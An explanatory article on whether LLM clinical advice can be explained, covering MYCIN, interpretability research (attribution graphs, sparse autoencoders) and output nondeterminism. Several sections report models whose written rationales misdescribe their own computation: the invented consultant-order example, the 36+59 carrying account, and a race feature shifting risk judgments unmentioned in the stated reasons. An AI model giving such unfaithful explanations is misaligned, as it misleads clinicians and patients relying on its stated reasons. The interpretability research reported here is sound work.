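# How far large language models can explain their clinical recommendations

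## What would explain a clinical recommendation?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. When a user enters a question, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The model's medical knowledge is stored in billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody enters it by hand. The model produces a recommendation and the reasons given for it in the same way, one token at a time.

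Doctors and nurses use such models for clinical decision support, meaning software that advises on a particular patient while the clinician makes the decision. Typically the clinician types a question or a case summary and gets back a few paragraphs with a recommendation, some reasons and often references. In October 2026 Vishal Patel and colleagues published a study of one such service, OpenEvidence, in *JAMA*. The service's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Of the queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) reports that the rest ranged from guideline searches to insurance appeal letters,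 and that 70% of surgeons' queries were about nonsurgical topics. Clinicians asking outside their own field have less knowledge to test the answer against, so they must rely more on the reasons given with it. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out that three of the study's authors come from OpenEvidence, and that the study measured use and so provides no evidence on whether the answers were right.

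The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered AI of all kinds, including LLMs, and drew responses from 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question on use in practice, 72% used at least one AI application in their work. (The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offers.) The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

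### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Software might recommend a transfusion for a 58-year-old with heart failure whose haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has fallen to 6.9 grams per decilitre (g/dL). The clinician would want to know whether the advice took the heart failure into account, since extra fluid can overload a weak heart. The patient would want to know, in ordinary words, why they should agree to the transfusion. The hospital that bought the software would want to know whether a mistake in this case would recur in the next hundred. If the patient came to harm, a court may want to know what the software produced, what information it used, and what the clinician could have noticed at the time.

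One explanation will rarely serve every reader. In *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025) observe that an explanation suited to a machine learning expert may be of no practical use to a nurse practitioner or a regulator.

Explanations have different purposes as well as different readers. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the builders of MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating infections, looked back on their work and gave five reasons for wanting such a program to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. They added that physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do, so they must understand why a consultant's recommendation is appropriate. An account that sounds right can be enough if the only aim is to get doctors to accept the program, but finding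 a fault requires a true account of what the program did.

Doctors have long asked for explanations. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians how much various abilities would matter in a computer consultant, on a scale from −2 to +2. The physicians rated the ability to explain its decisions highest, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis at −0.45. More than half of them had signed up for a course on medical computing, so they were not typical doctors. Still, they were more willing to accept errors than unexplained advice, perhaps because a doctor who can see the reasons has some chance of catching an error.

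### A rule with one step

Suppose the transfusion advice comes from a program with a single written rule: if haemoglobin is below 7 g/dL, transfuse. Real transfusion decisions depend on more than one number, so this rule is only an illustration. The program compares the patient's haemoglobin of 6.9 with 7 and prints "transfuse" because 6.9 is lower.

The program gives the same answer whenever a clinician enters the same patient, and its single step is visible, so anyone can redo it. The clinician can also see what would change the answer, since the program would not recommend a transfusion at 7.1. The rule leaves out age and heart failure, so the clinician has to deal with the worry about fluid themselves. The explanation shows the clinician where their own judgement has to start, but it does not make the advice good.

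### Three meanings of "deterministic"

People call a program like this deterministic, and often complain that LLMs are not. The word covers three separate properties.

An output is *repeatable* if the same input, under the same conditions, gives the same output every time. A *checkable route* is a sequence of stated steps, each following a stated rule, that leads from the patient's data to the answer. In computer science, a *sufficient explanation*, or abductive explanation, is a smallest set of facts about the case that guarantees the system's answer, whatever the other facts are. Let *f* be the system and *x* the patient. A set of facts *S* about *x* is sufficient if *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every possible patient *y* who shares the facts in *S*.

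For the 58-year-old, *S* has one member, the haemoglobin of 6.9. The recommendation would be the same if the age, the sex or the state of the heart were different. A rule with two thresholds shows why *S* has to be as small as possible. Under this rule, the program recommends transfusion if the haemoglobin is below 7, or below 8 if the patient has chest pain. Both facts are needed to explain the recommendation for a patient at 7.5 with chest pain. If the same patient were at 6.9, the haemoglobin alone would be enough, and mentioning the pain would mislead the reader about what the recommendation depended on.

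The transfusion rule has all three properties, but a system can have one without the others. A sealed program could print "transfuse" for this patient a thousand times in a row without showing how it reached that answer. (An LLM may not even give the same answer each time. Mesinovic and colleagues note that running the same model again on the same input can produce a different output.) Conversely, a program that finds two antibiotics equally suitable could draw a random number, record it, and pick the first drug if the number is even. An auditor can check every line of that record, but tomorrow's run may pick the other drug, and no set of facts about the patient guarantees the choice.

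An explanation can also guarantee a recommendation without showing the route the system took to reach it. If a sealed program takes ten yes-or-no inputs, one of them "haemoglobin below 7", there are only 1,024 possible patients, and a tester can run them all. If the program recommends a transfusion for every patient with that input set to "yes", the tester has a sufficient explanation without having seen any of the program's steps. In principle, any repeatable system that works from the facts of the case has a sufficient explanation, because the complete list of facts fixes the answer. But it is hard to find one short enough to be worth reading. If a model's vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token notes has 4,699 digits, so a tester cannot run them all.

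### An uncertain conclusion is a different matter

None of this requires medicine to be certain. Suppose that 10% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and that a positive test has a likelihood ratio of 9, meaning that a positive result is nine times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone without it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

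posterior odds = (0.10 / 0.90) × 9 = 1, so the probability of disease = 1 / (1 + 1) = 50%.

Counting patients gives the same result. Of 1,000 people with these symptoms, 100 have the disease. If the test detects 90 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, half of the 180 positive results are correct.

A result of 50% leaves the diagnosis very uncertain, but the reasoning behind it has all the strengths of the transfusion rule. The output is repeatable, each step can be checked, and the result follows necessarily from the two starting figures. A doctor who disagrees knows what to challenge. For example, the 10% may have come from a hospital clinic, while this patient went to a general practice.

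A *probabilistic explanation* accounts for an answer in averages, estimates or likelihoods, without guaranteeing that the answer follows. For example, "Haemoglobin usually carries the most weight in this model's transfusion advice" may well be true, but it does not establish whether haemoglobin carried any weight for this patient. The fault at issue with LLMs is in the explanation of how the answer arose, so a calculator that reports "50%" does not share it merely by giving a probability.

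It would also be unfair to hold an LLM's written reasoning to the standard of a mathematical proof. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) sets out a scheme for scoring the reasoning in LLM responses. It assesses whether each inference is clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point, which is about what one would ask of a colleague. It does not require each step to follow by strict logic, because clinical reasoning is often probabilistic.

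### Faithful and plausible

Reasoning can be defensible and still misdescribe how an answer was produced. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the answer, and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose an LLM reads the 58-year-old's whole admission note, recommends a transfusion, and writes that a haemoglobin of 6.9 is below the threshold of 7. The note also contains the line "consultant has ordered two units of blood". Suppose too that the model stops recommending a transfusion when someone deletes that line, and recommends one again when they restore it and change the haemoglobin to a healthy 13. The model is then following the order, so its stated reason is unfaithful, although it is medically sound and plausible. This would cause harm if the next patient's note contained an order that somebody entered by mistake,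 because the clinician would wrongly take the model's agreement for an independent second opinion.

Exposing this required changing the input and checking the output again, because a more careful reading of the explanation would not have revealed it. Jiang and colleagues say a claim of faithfulness needs this kind of test. They make no such claim for their own rubric, which scores "expressed clinical reasoning", the reasoning visible in the response. They warn that a high score is not direct evidence of the process inside the model.

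The vocabulary in this field often blurs the distinction. Mesinovic and colleagues define four terms, adapting the definitions from their own earlier survey. Explainability is "the ability to understand and not just interpret the decisions" of an AI system. Interpretability is how well one can make sense of the outputs from the behaviour of the input features. Trust is the system's ability to satisfy certain measures of confidence in its predictions, which makes it a property of the system rather than, as in everyday usage, of the person relying on it. Transparency means that the people concerned can find out the system's motivation, design and implementation, through documentation, testing or other means. Interpretability is the closest of the four to faithfulness because it relates the output to the input.

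Their example of a "faithfulness metric", however, tests whether an LLM's explanation for choosing a blood-pressure drug agrees with clinical guidelines. The transfusion explanation above would pass such a test if the guideline set a threshold of 7. Agreement with guidelines is well worth measuring, but it only shows whether the stated reason is medically sound, and a model can give a sound reason that played no part in its answer.

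### MYCIN, the historical standard

Medical software once offered explanations that were faithful by construction. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, was an *expert system*, a program that reasons with rules its builders have collected from specialists. Under a typical rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The .8 is a certainty factor, a number for the strength of the conclusion.

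*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a doctor could question MYCIN about its reasoning. In one session, the program asks whether a patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the infection did not come from the hospital, there is evidence, with a certainty factor of .8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY moves up a level and shows the rule that would use that family to identify the organism. The doctor can also type HOW to see how the program reached an earlier conclusion. For the organism's relation to oxygen, it cites Rule 27 and its certainty factors. For the gram stain, it prints "You said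 so" and the number of the question that the doctor had answered.

As MYCIN worked, it kept a history tree that recorded each goal, each rule it tried, and whether the rule succeeded or failed. It answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it. It could also use this record to explain why it had rejected an alternative. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, for example, it looked for the rules that would have identified streptococcus and reported what had blocked them. The explanation was a printout of the steps that had produced the advice, so it could hardly differ from them. As in the Bayes example, the conclusions were uncertain throughout, though MYCIN used certainty factors instead of probabilities.

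MYCIN's advice was also good within its narrow field. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN and to human prescribers, including five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty. Eight outside experts then judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved. The experts rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five specialists. Ten cases is a small sample, but the result is some evidence that a program can keep its reasoning open to inspection without giving up competence.

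MYCIN could not justify its rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes how Clancey found this out when he tried to use them to teach medical students. One rule held that a patient under eight should not receive the antibiotic tetracycline. MYCIN could show that it had applied this rule, but the program did not contain the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The transfusion rule has the same gap. Its one step is clear, but nothing in it explains why the threshold is 7. Clancey noticed that doctors, too, very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct.

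Asked about tetracycline for a six-year-old, an LLM will readily explain the risk to teeth and growing bone, a justification that MYCIN lacked. But unlike MYCIN, it keeps no history tree, so a doctor has no record to check whether that risk influenced the answer.

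## Why are a language model's reasons hard to find inside it?

MYCIN's history tree recorded goals and rules that a doctor could read. An LLM's record can be far more detailed, since anyone who runs the model on their own computers can save every number it computes while producing an answer. But those numbers are unlabeled, and most research on the insides of LLMs tries to work out what they represent.

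### From the note to the next word

Suppose a hospital gives the note on the 58-year-old with heart failure to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a fairly small model from Alibaba that anyone can download. The software splits the note into tokens and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. Each vector in this model has 3,584 numbers (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretability without actionability*). At this stage the vector for "6" is the same whether the 6 belongs to a haemoglobin result or a bed number. The model's 28 layers then add information about context to the vectors.

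Each layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information between tokens. From every token's vector, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are themselves vectors. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the results into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the formula:

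Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of a query. Softmax converts any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With these weights, the vector at "6.9" can take in information from the earlier word "haemoglobin".

The layer's other part, the *multilayer perceptron*, works on each token separately. It contains thousands of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights fixed in training, adds them up and passes on a result. The layer adds the outputs of both parts to the token's vector, and the next layer starts from the sum.

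After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final token with every entry in its vocabulary and produces 152,064 scores, one for each possible next token. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the software uses them to pick the next token.

An engineer could redo every step of the model's computation, since each is a multiplication, an addition or some other stated operation. But for a note of 1,000 tokens, the vectors leaving the 28 layers contain about 100 million numbers. None of them is labelled "low haemoglobin", so a clinician has no step to agree or disagree with.

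### A model with readable numbers

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no predictions, also turns numbers into a probability. Suppose a hospital fitted one to its past transfusion decisions and got this formula (the figures are invented):

score = 14 − 2 × haemoglobin + 1 × chest pain − 0.5 × heart failure

Chest pain and heart failure count as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the probability of recommending a transfusion is 1 / (1 + e^−score). The 58-year-old has no chest pain, so the score is 14 − 13.8 − 0.5 = −0.3 and the probability is 43%. Without the heart failure, the score would be 0.2 and the probability 55%. The clinician wanted to know whether the advice took the heart failure into account. It did, and the heart failure lowered the probability by 12 percentage points.

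The regression's coefficients describe a pattern in past decisions but do not justify it, just as MYCIN's rule about tetracycline did not include its own justification. Still, each coefficient applies to an input that somebody named. An LLM has billions of coefficients, but a typical one might multiply the 2,041st number in a vector halfway through the model, and nobody decided what that number should represent.

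### Many concepts in the same units

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that neurons typically perform many seemingly unrelated functions, so researchers can't identify a model's concepts just by labeling its neurons one by one. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts.

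A toy example shows how three concepts can fit into two numbers. Let anaemia be (1, 0), pregnancy (−0.5, 0.87) and fracture (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows spaced evenly around a circle. We can measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each current number by the matching number in the concept's pair, adding the two products, and treating a negative total as zero. If the note is about pregnancy alone, the reading for pregnancy is 1 and the other two are 0, so the readings identify the concept correctly. But someone who inspects only the first number sees −0.5, which is also what they would see for a fracture.

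The readings become less accurate when concepts occur together. For a pregnant patient with anaemia, the pairs add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for anaemia and pregnancy both drop to 0.5. The arrangement works well as long as few concepts are active at once, and a vector with thousands of numbers can represent a great many concepts.

### Pulling the concepts apart

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo the crowding. It is a small extra network that researchers train on the vectors from one layer of an LLM. It converts a vector *h* into a much longer list *z*, whose entries are called features, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

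z = f(h), ĥ = Wz + b

Training pushes the rebuilt vector ĥ to be close to *h* while keeping nearly all the features at zero. Researchers hope that each feature will then match one concept. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) applied one such autoencoder to the model Qwen3-8B. The autoencoder expands 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features and lets 100 of them be active at a time.

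The features also have no names, so people or another LLM label each one by looking at the passages where it is most active. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that labels written from general text can be badly wrong for clinical notes, which would mislead a clinician who read them. A feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was often active on heart valve replacements. Another, labeled as being about highway development, was active on words such as "bypass" and related to blood flow in clinical notes.

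A list of active features also does not show which of them affected the answer. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs*, which are meant to show this. They train a *replacement model*, which uses readable features in place of the original's multilayer perceptrons. They then draw a graph for one prompt and one output token, linking the input tokens, the active features and the output. The strength of each link is the activity of the source feature multiplied by a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of the links coming into it. If an "anaemia" feature has an activity of 3 and its weight on a "transfusion" feature is 0.4, the link adds 1.2 to the "transfusion" feature's input.

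Even short prompts can produce millions of links, so the software discards the weaker ones and the researchers group similar features by hand. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in that model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### How much the copy leaves out

The replacement model is an approximate copy. Ameisen and colleagues used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, and still had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts after the researchers removed the easy ones.

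When they study a single prompt, they fill the gap with "error nodes", which make the copy's output match the original exactly but have no interpretation. In one representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output could be followed all the way back to the words of the prompt. The remaining 39% started in error nodes. (These percentages measure different things, so they do not add up to a single "share explained".)

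The method also takes the attention weights as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. In the earlier example, the transfusion advice depended on a line saying that a consultant had ordered blood. A graph might reveal that line's influence, but it would not explain why the model used the order instead of the haemoglobin.

### The pregnant patient

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to a diagnostic question. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were mildly raised. They asked the model to choose one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine), both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication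 involving high blood pressure.

The prompt never mentions pre-eclampsia, but the researchers found active features in the model that also respond to the word itself and to discussions of the condition. According to the graph, features for the patient's state and symptoms activated these pre-eclampsia features, which activated features for other signs of the disease, including the two likely answers. Pregnancy was the strongest input, followed by blood pressure, and the other findings contributed less. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a reasonable alternative diagnosis, were also active.

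The researchers then suppressed the pre-eclampsia features in the original model. The features for the associated symptoms became inactive, and the most likely answer changed to asking about decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. This is good evidence that the pre-eclampsia features mattered, because random damage could also have changed the answer but would have been unlikely to produce a sensible question about the second most likely diagnosis.

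In its written rationale, the model had also stated that the presentation strongly suggested pre-eclampsia. The traced computation included the same diagnosis, so the rationale was faithful at least to that extent. The graph also shows how much each finding counted, which the rationale left out.

Three further cases were less consistent. For a young woman with fever, confusion and a stiff neck, features for meningitis led to a question about a rash, much as a doctor would expect. For a sudden severe headache, features for bleeding around the brain led to a question about neck stiffness, but features for meningitis were also active, although meningitis was not particularly likely. For a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model proposed asking about chest pain. Features for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart) supported that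 answer, but they received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. The researchers could not tell whether the model was really weighing this diagnosis against another, although its written rationale for the question was orderly and confident.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. They say that even in the successful cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The pre-eclampsia case had textbook symptoms and an obvious leading diagnosis. They warn that this case should not encourage anyone to trust a model's medical answers without a human expert.

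### How the model adds 36 and 59

A model's account of how it reached an answer can be far from the computation it performed. This is easier to see with a sum than with a diagnosis, because everyone knows the method taught at school. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had worked this out, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

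The graph instead showed two groups of features working in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other worked out the last digit from a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results into 95, with no sign of carrying a 1.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for the final 6. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 instead gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92.

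Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to do sums and learns to explain them through different processes. The explanations imitate those in its training text, where people carry the 1. Nothing in the answer would have alerted a reader, since the sum was right and the stated method is a valid one. A doctor reading a textbook justification for a correct treatment is in the same position. (Whether written medical reasoning misleads in this way as a rule is a question for experiments on the reasoning itself.)

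### Looking inside models with clinical notes

Since 2025, several groups have applied these methods to larger sets of medical cases, using models that anyone can download. In the most extensive of these studies, *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) sorted 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, each with a billing code assigned by an expert, into 17 broad groups such as circulatory or respiratory disease. They then looked for matching features in 11 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

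Every model tested had features that separated one group of notes from the rest. At the best layer, a single feature did this with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen family and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma family. AUC is the chance that a note from the group scores higher than a note from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. The features were largely inactive when the model saw only the name of a disease, which suggests that they respond to the clinical story and not just to vocabulary.

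To find out whether the models use this information, the researchers added the direction for the correct group to the model's activity and asked the model to choose among the 17 groups. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the probability of the right answer rose about 7 percentage points from 38%. Adding random directions of the same size accounted for part of the rise, leaving about 4 points for the concept itself. The average effect was positive in all 11 models but tiny in some. In two of the Gemma-based models, no effect remained after subtracting that of random directions.

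The researchers could read the disease group from almost any layer, but adding the direction had the most effect roughly 60% to 85% of the way through the Qwen models. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the effect there was more than ten times as large as at other layers where the disease group was just as easy to read. Finding a concept at a particular layer is therefore poor evidence that the model is using it there.

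Fraile Navarro and colleagues came to a similar conclusion from 60 triage cases, in which the model had to decide how urgently a patient needed care. Each case appeared once with a request for a free-text answer and once with four lettered options. Changing the format raised or lowered accuracy depending on the model. On cases in conversational language, Gemma 3 4B was 16.7 percentage points more accurate with free text than with lettered options, while Gemma 3 12B was 10 points less accurate.

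While the models processed the case, their medical features were active in both formats, and a simple classifier could detect emergencies from the internal activity with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00. But the medical features were inactive at the token where the model was about to choose a letter. In both Gemma models, features tied to the multiple-choice instructions accounted for over 91% of the direct influence on the letter scores. The researchers picked out only three medical features per layer, so others may have carried the clinical information. The autoencoders also missed about 14% of the activity in the Gemma models and 34% in Qwen3-8B.

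In two Gemma 2 models, Ahsan and Wallace found a feature that was active on mentions of Black patients, and also on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. They increased the feature's activity while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether the patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Doing the same with a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. The models' written reasons never mentioned race. Because the researchers increased the feature's activity artificially, the experiment shows that the feature can change the models' answers, but not how often it does so with ordinary notes.

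### Finding an error without being able to fix it

Researchers who can find a concept inside a model might hope to use it to correct the model's mistakes. Basu and colleagues tried this on 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. Qwen 2.5 7B detected only 65 of the hazards (45%), but a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98.

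The researchers describe this as a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions. That figure needs some caution because it subtracts a detection rate from an AUC, which is a different kind of measurement. The program that scored the answers also missed some valid warnings, and a better version raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%. A gap probably remains, but it is much smaller than the reported figure suggests.

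The researchers then tried four ways of changing the models' internal activity to make the models catch hazards they had missed. One method used Steerling-8B, a model designed to be readable, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts.

| What the researchers changed | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Named hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
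| Sparse autoencoder features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen's activity at layer 22, shifted towards that of detected cases | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen's activity at layer 23, shifted in the same way but more strongly | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Even the best method left about three quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. The result for Steerling-8B is the most discouraging because its concepts are labeled, yet changing the hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. The researchers think that most of the computation bypasses the named concepts. The sparse autoencoder's result of zero is harder to interpret because they had trained it on only 400 cases, about 1,455 of its features were active at a time, compared with around 100 in other studies, and changing random features had no effect either.

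### Has anyone done causal analysis in medicine?

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, whose scoring scheme for clinical reasoning came up earlier, also reviewed the wider literature in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2026). They reported finding no clinical work that performed causal mediation on a model's internal representations or compared its internal reasoning with what it writes. A single reviewer screened the sources, and the team did not keep a complete search log.

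This was already out of date as a general statement about causal work. In November 2025, Ahsan and Wallace had changed an internal feature and compared the effect with the model's written reasons, and Basu and colleagues had published their interventions in March 2026. Two other studies used activation patching, in which researchers copy internal activity from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025) used it, among other methods, to map where five open models store medical knowledge. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) looked for where biomedical models encode groups of drugs.

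The review is more accurate if "causal mediation" is meant strictly, as measuring how much of an input's effect on the answer passes through a particular internal component. Turning a feature up shows that it can change an answer, but not how much it contributed without that intervention. None of these studies traces how a model gets from a real patient's record to the final text of a treatment recommendation and then compares that process with the reasons the model gave.

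Researchers are doing similar work on models that read medical images. *PSF-Med* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, to find out why its answers sometimes flip when a user rewords the question. The autoencoder left only 0.54% of the variance unexplained, so the unexplained share depends heavily on the model and the layer. *CRAFT* (2026) traces the internal circuits behind a model's overconfident answers and dampens those circuits so that the model can decline to answer.

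### What a clinician can get from these tools

Attribution graphs can explain very little at the bedside. Each graph explains a single token, and a recommendation of a few paragraphs has hundreds. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph clearly, and longer to test that understanding. The result is a probabilistic estimate of which concepts influenced the answer and by how much, with a remainder that nobody can interpret.

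The tools are more useful to people who test a model before clinicians rely on it. They could check whether a feature for race affects risk assessments, as Ahsan and Wallace did, which they could not have learned from the model's written reasons. Basu and colleagues suggest using their classifier separately to send doubtful cases to a human, without changing the model's activity. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that reviewers comparing pairs of answers tended to prefer the one during which the relevant disease feature had been more active. The reviewers' preferences matched the feature's activity in 76% of the quarter of pairs with the largest differences, but in only 56% of pairs overall, which is close to chance. The reviewers were one orthopaedic resident and one medical student, so the finding is worth following up but is not yet a way to choose between answers.

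All of this requires access to the model's internals. Anthropic has released its tracing tools as open-source software, and *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) connected them to a website where people can explore the graphs without writing code. But the software needs a model that already has trained replacement features, as PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page explains, and training them requires running the model and recording its activity. A company that keeps its model closed lets customers only send text and receive text, so outsiders cannot read or suppress any of the activity in between.

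Anthropic could trace the pre-eclampsia answer because it owns Claude 3.5 Haiku. A hospital that pays to use the same model could ask it the same question but couldn't trace how it produced the answer. The hospital could study an open model instead, but the results might not apply to Claude, because the effects varied so much even among the 11 models that Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared. The hospital therefore depends on what Anthropic chooses to investigate and publish for evidence about the closed model it uses.

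## Does the same patient get the same answer twice?

A hospital that cannot look inside a model can still send it the same case twice and compare the answers, which often differ. Some of the variation is intentional, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. The rest comes from the way servers do arithmetic and can persist even with the randomness turned off.

### Drawing the next token

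Softmax turns the model's scores into probabilities, and *temperature* is the setting that controls how randomly the software then picks among the likely tokens. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, give the formula that combines the two:

p(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(u) / T)

Here z(v) is the score of token v, T is the temperature, and the sum covers every token u in the vocabulary.

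Suppose a model is about to state its recommendation and only two tokens have a real chance of coming next, "transfuse" with a score of 2.0 and "observe" with 1.6. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39 and 4.95, so the probability of "transfuse" is 7.39 / 12.34, or about 60%, and "observe" gets the other 40%. At temperature 0.2, dividing the scores by the temperature gives 10 and 8, and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. The model's original scores are the same in both cases, but the software picks the higher-scoring token more often at the lower temperature.

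If a model at temperature 1 gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and a clinician asks five times, the chance that all five answers agree is 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 9%. At temperature 0.2 the chance is 53%, so the clinician would still see the advice change in nearly half of such tests, even though the patient, the question and the model were the same.

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and picks the token with the highest score. In theory, the model then gives the same output whenever it gets the same input.

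### Why temperature 0 still varies

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, describes a test of the theory. The laboratory asked a large open model from Alibaba to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

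The cause is rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

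The order changes because the server processes users' requests together in batches of varying size. When a batch is large, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. With a smaller batch, the software may split a long sum among several cores to keep them all in use, which changes the order of addition. The rounding in one doctor's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the service.

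A server that received the same set of requests again would produce the same answers. But the doctor sends only one of those requests and can neither see nor control the others, so the same question can get a different answer when the other requests change. Many engineers had blamed the variation on the processor cores, which can finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines argues that this is the wrong explanation for LLMs, since repeating one large multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

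A rounding error can change the chosen token only when the top two scores are almost equal. A gap like the one between 2.0 and 1.6 would normally be too wide. But a recommendation of several paragraphs has hundreds of tokens, so there are many chances for a near-tie, and a changed token in an early sentence can affect all the text after it.

Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, a property called *batch invariance*. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The new version was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it took 55 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, or 42 after the company improved one component, compared with 26 for the standard software. Whoever runs the servers can therefore have repeatable output if they accept slower responses, but a clinician using a chatbot usually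 can't even see the temperature setting.

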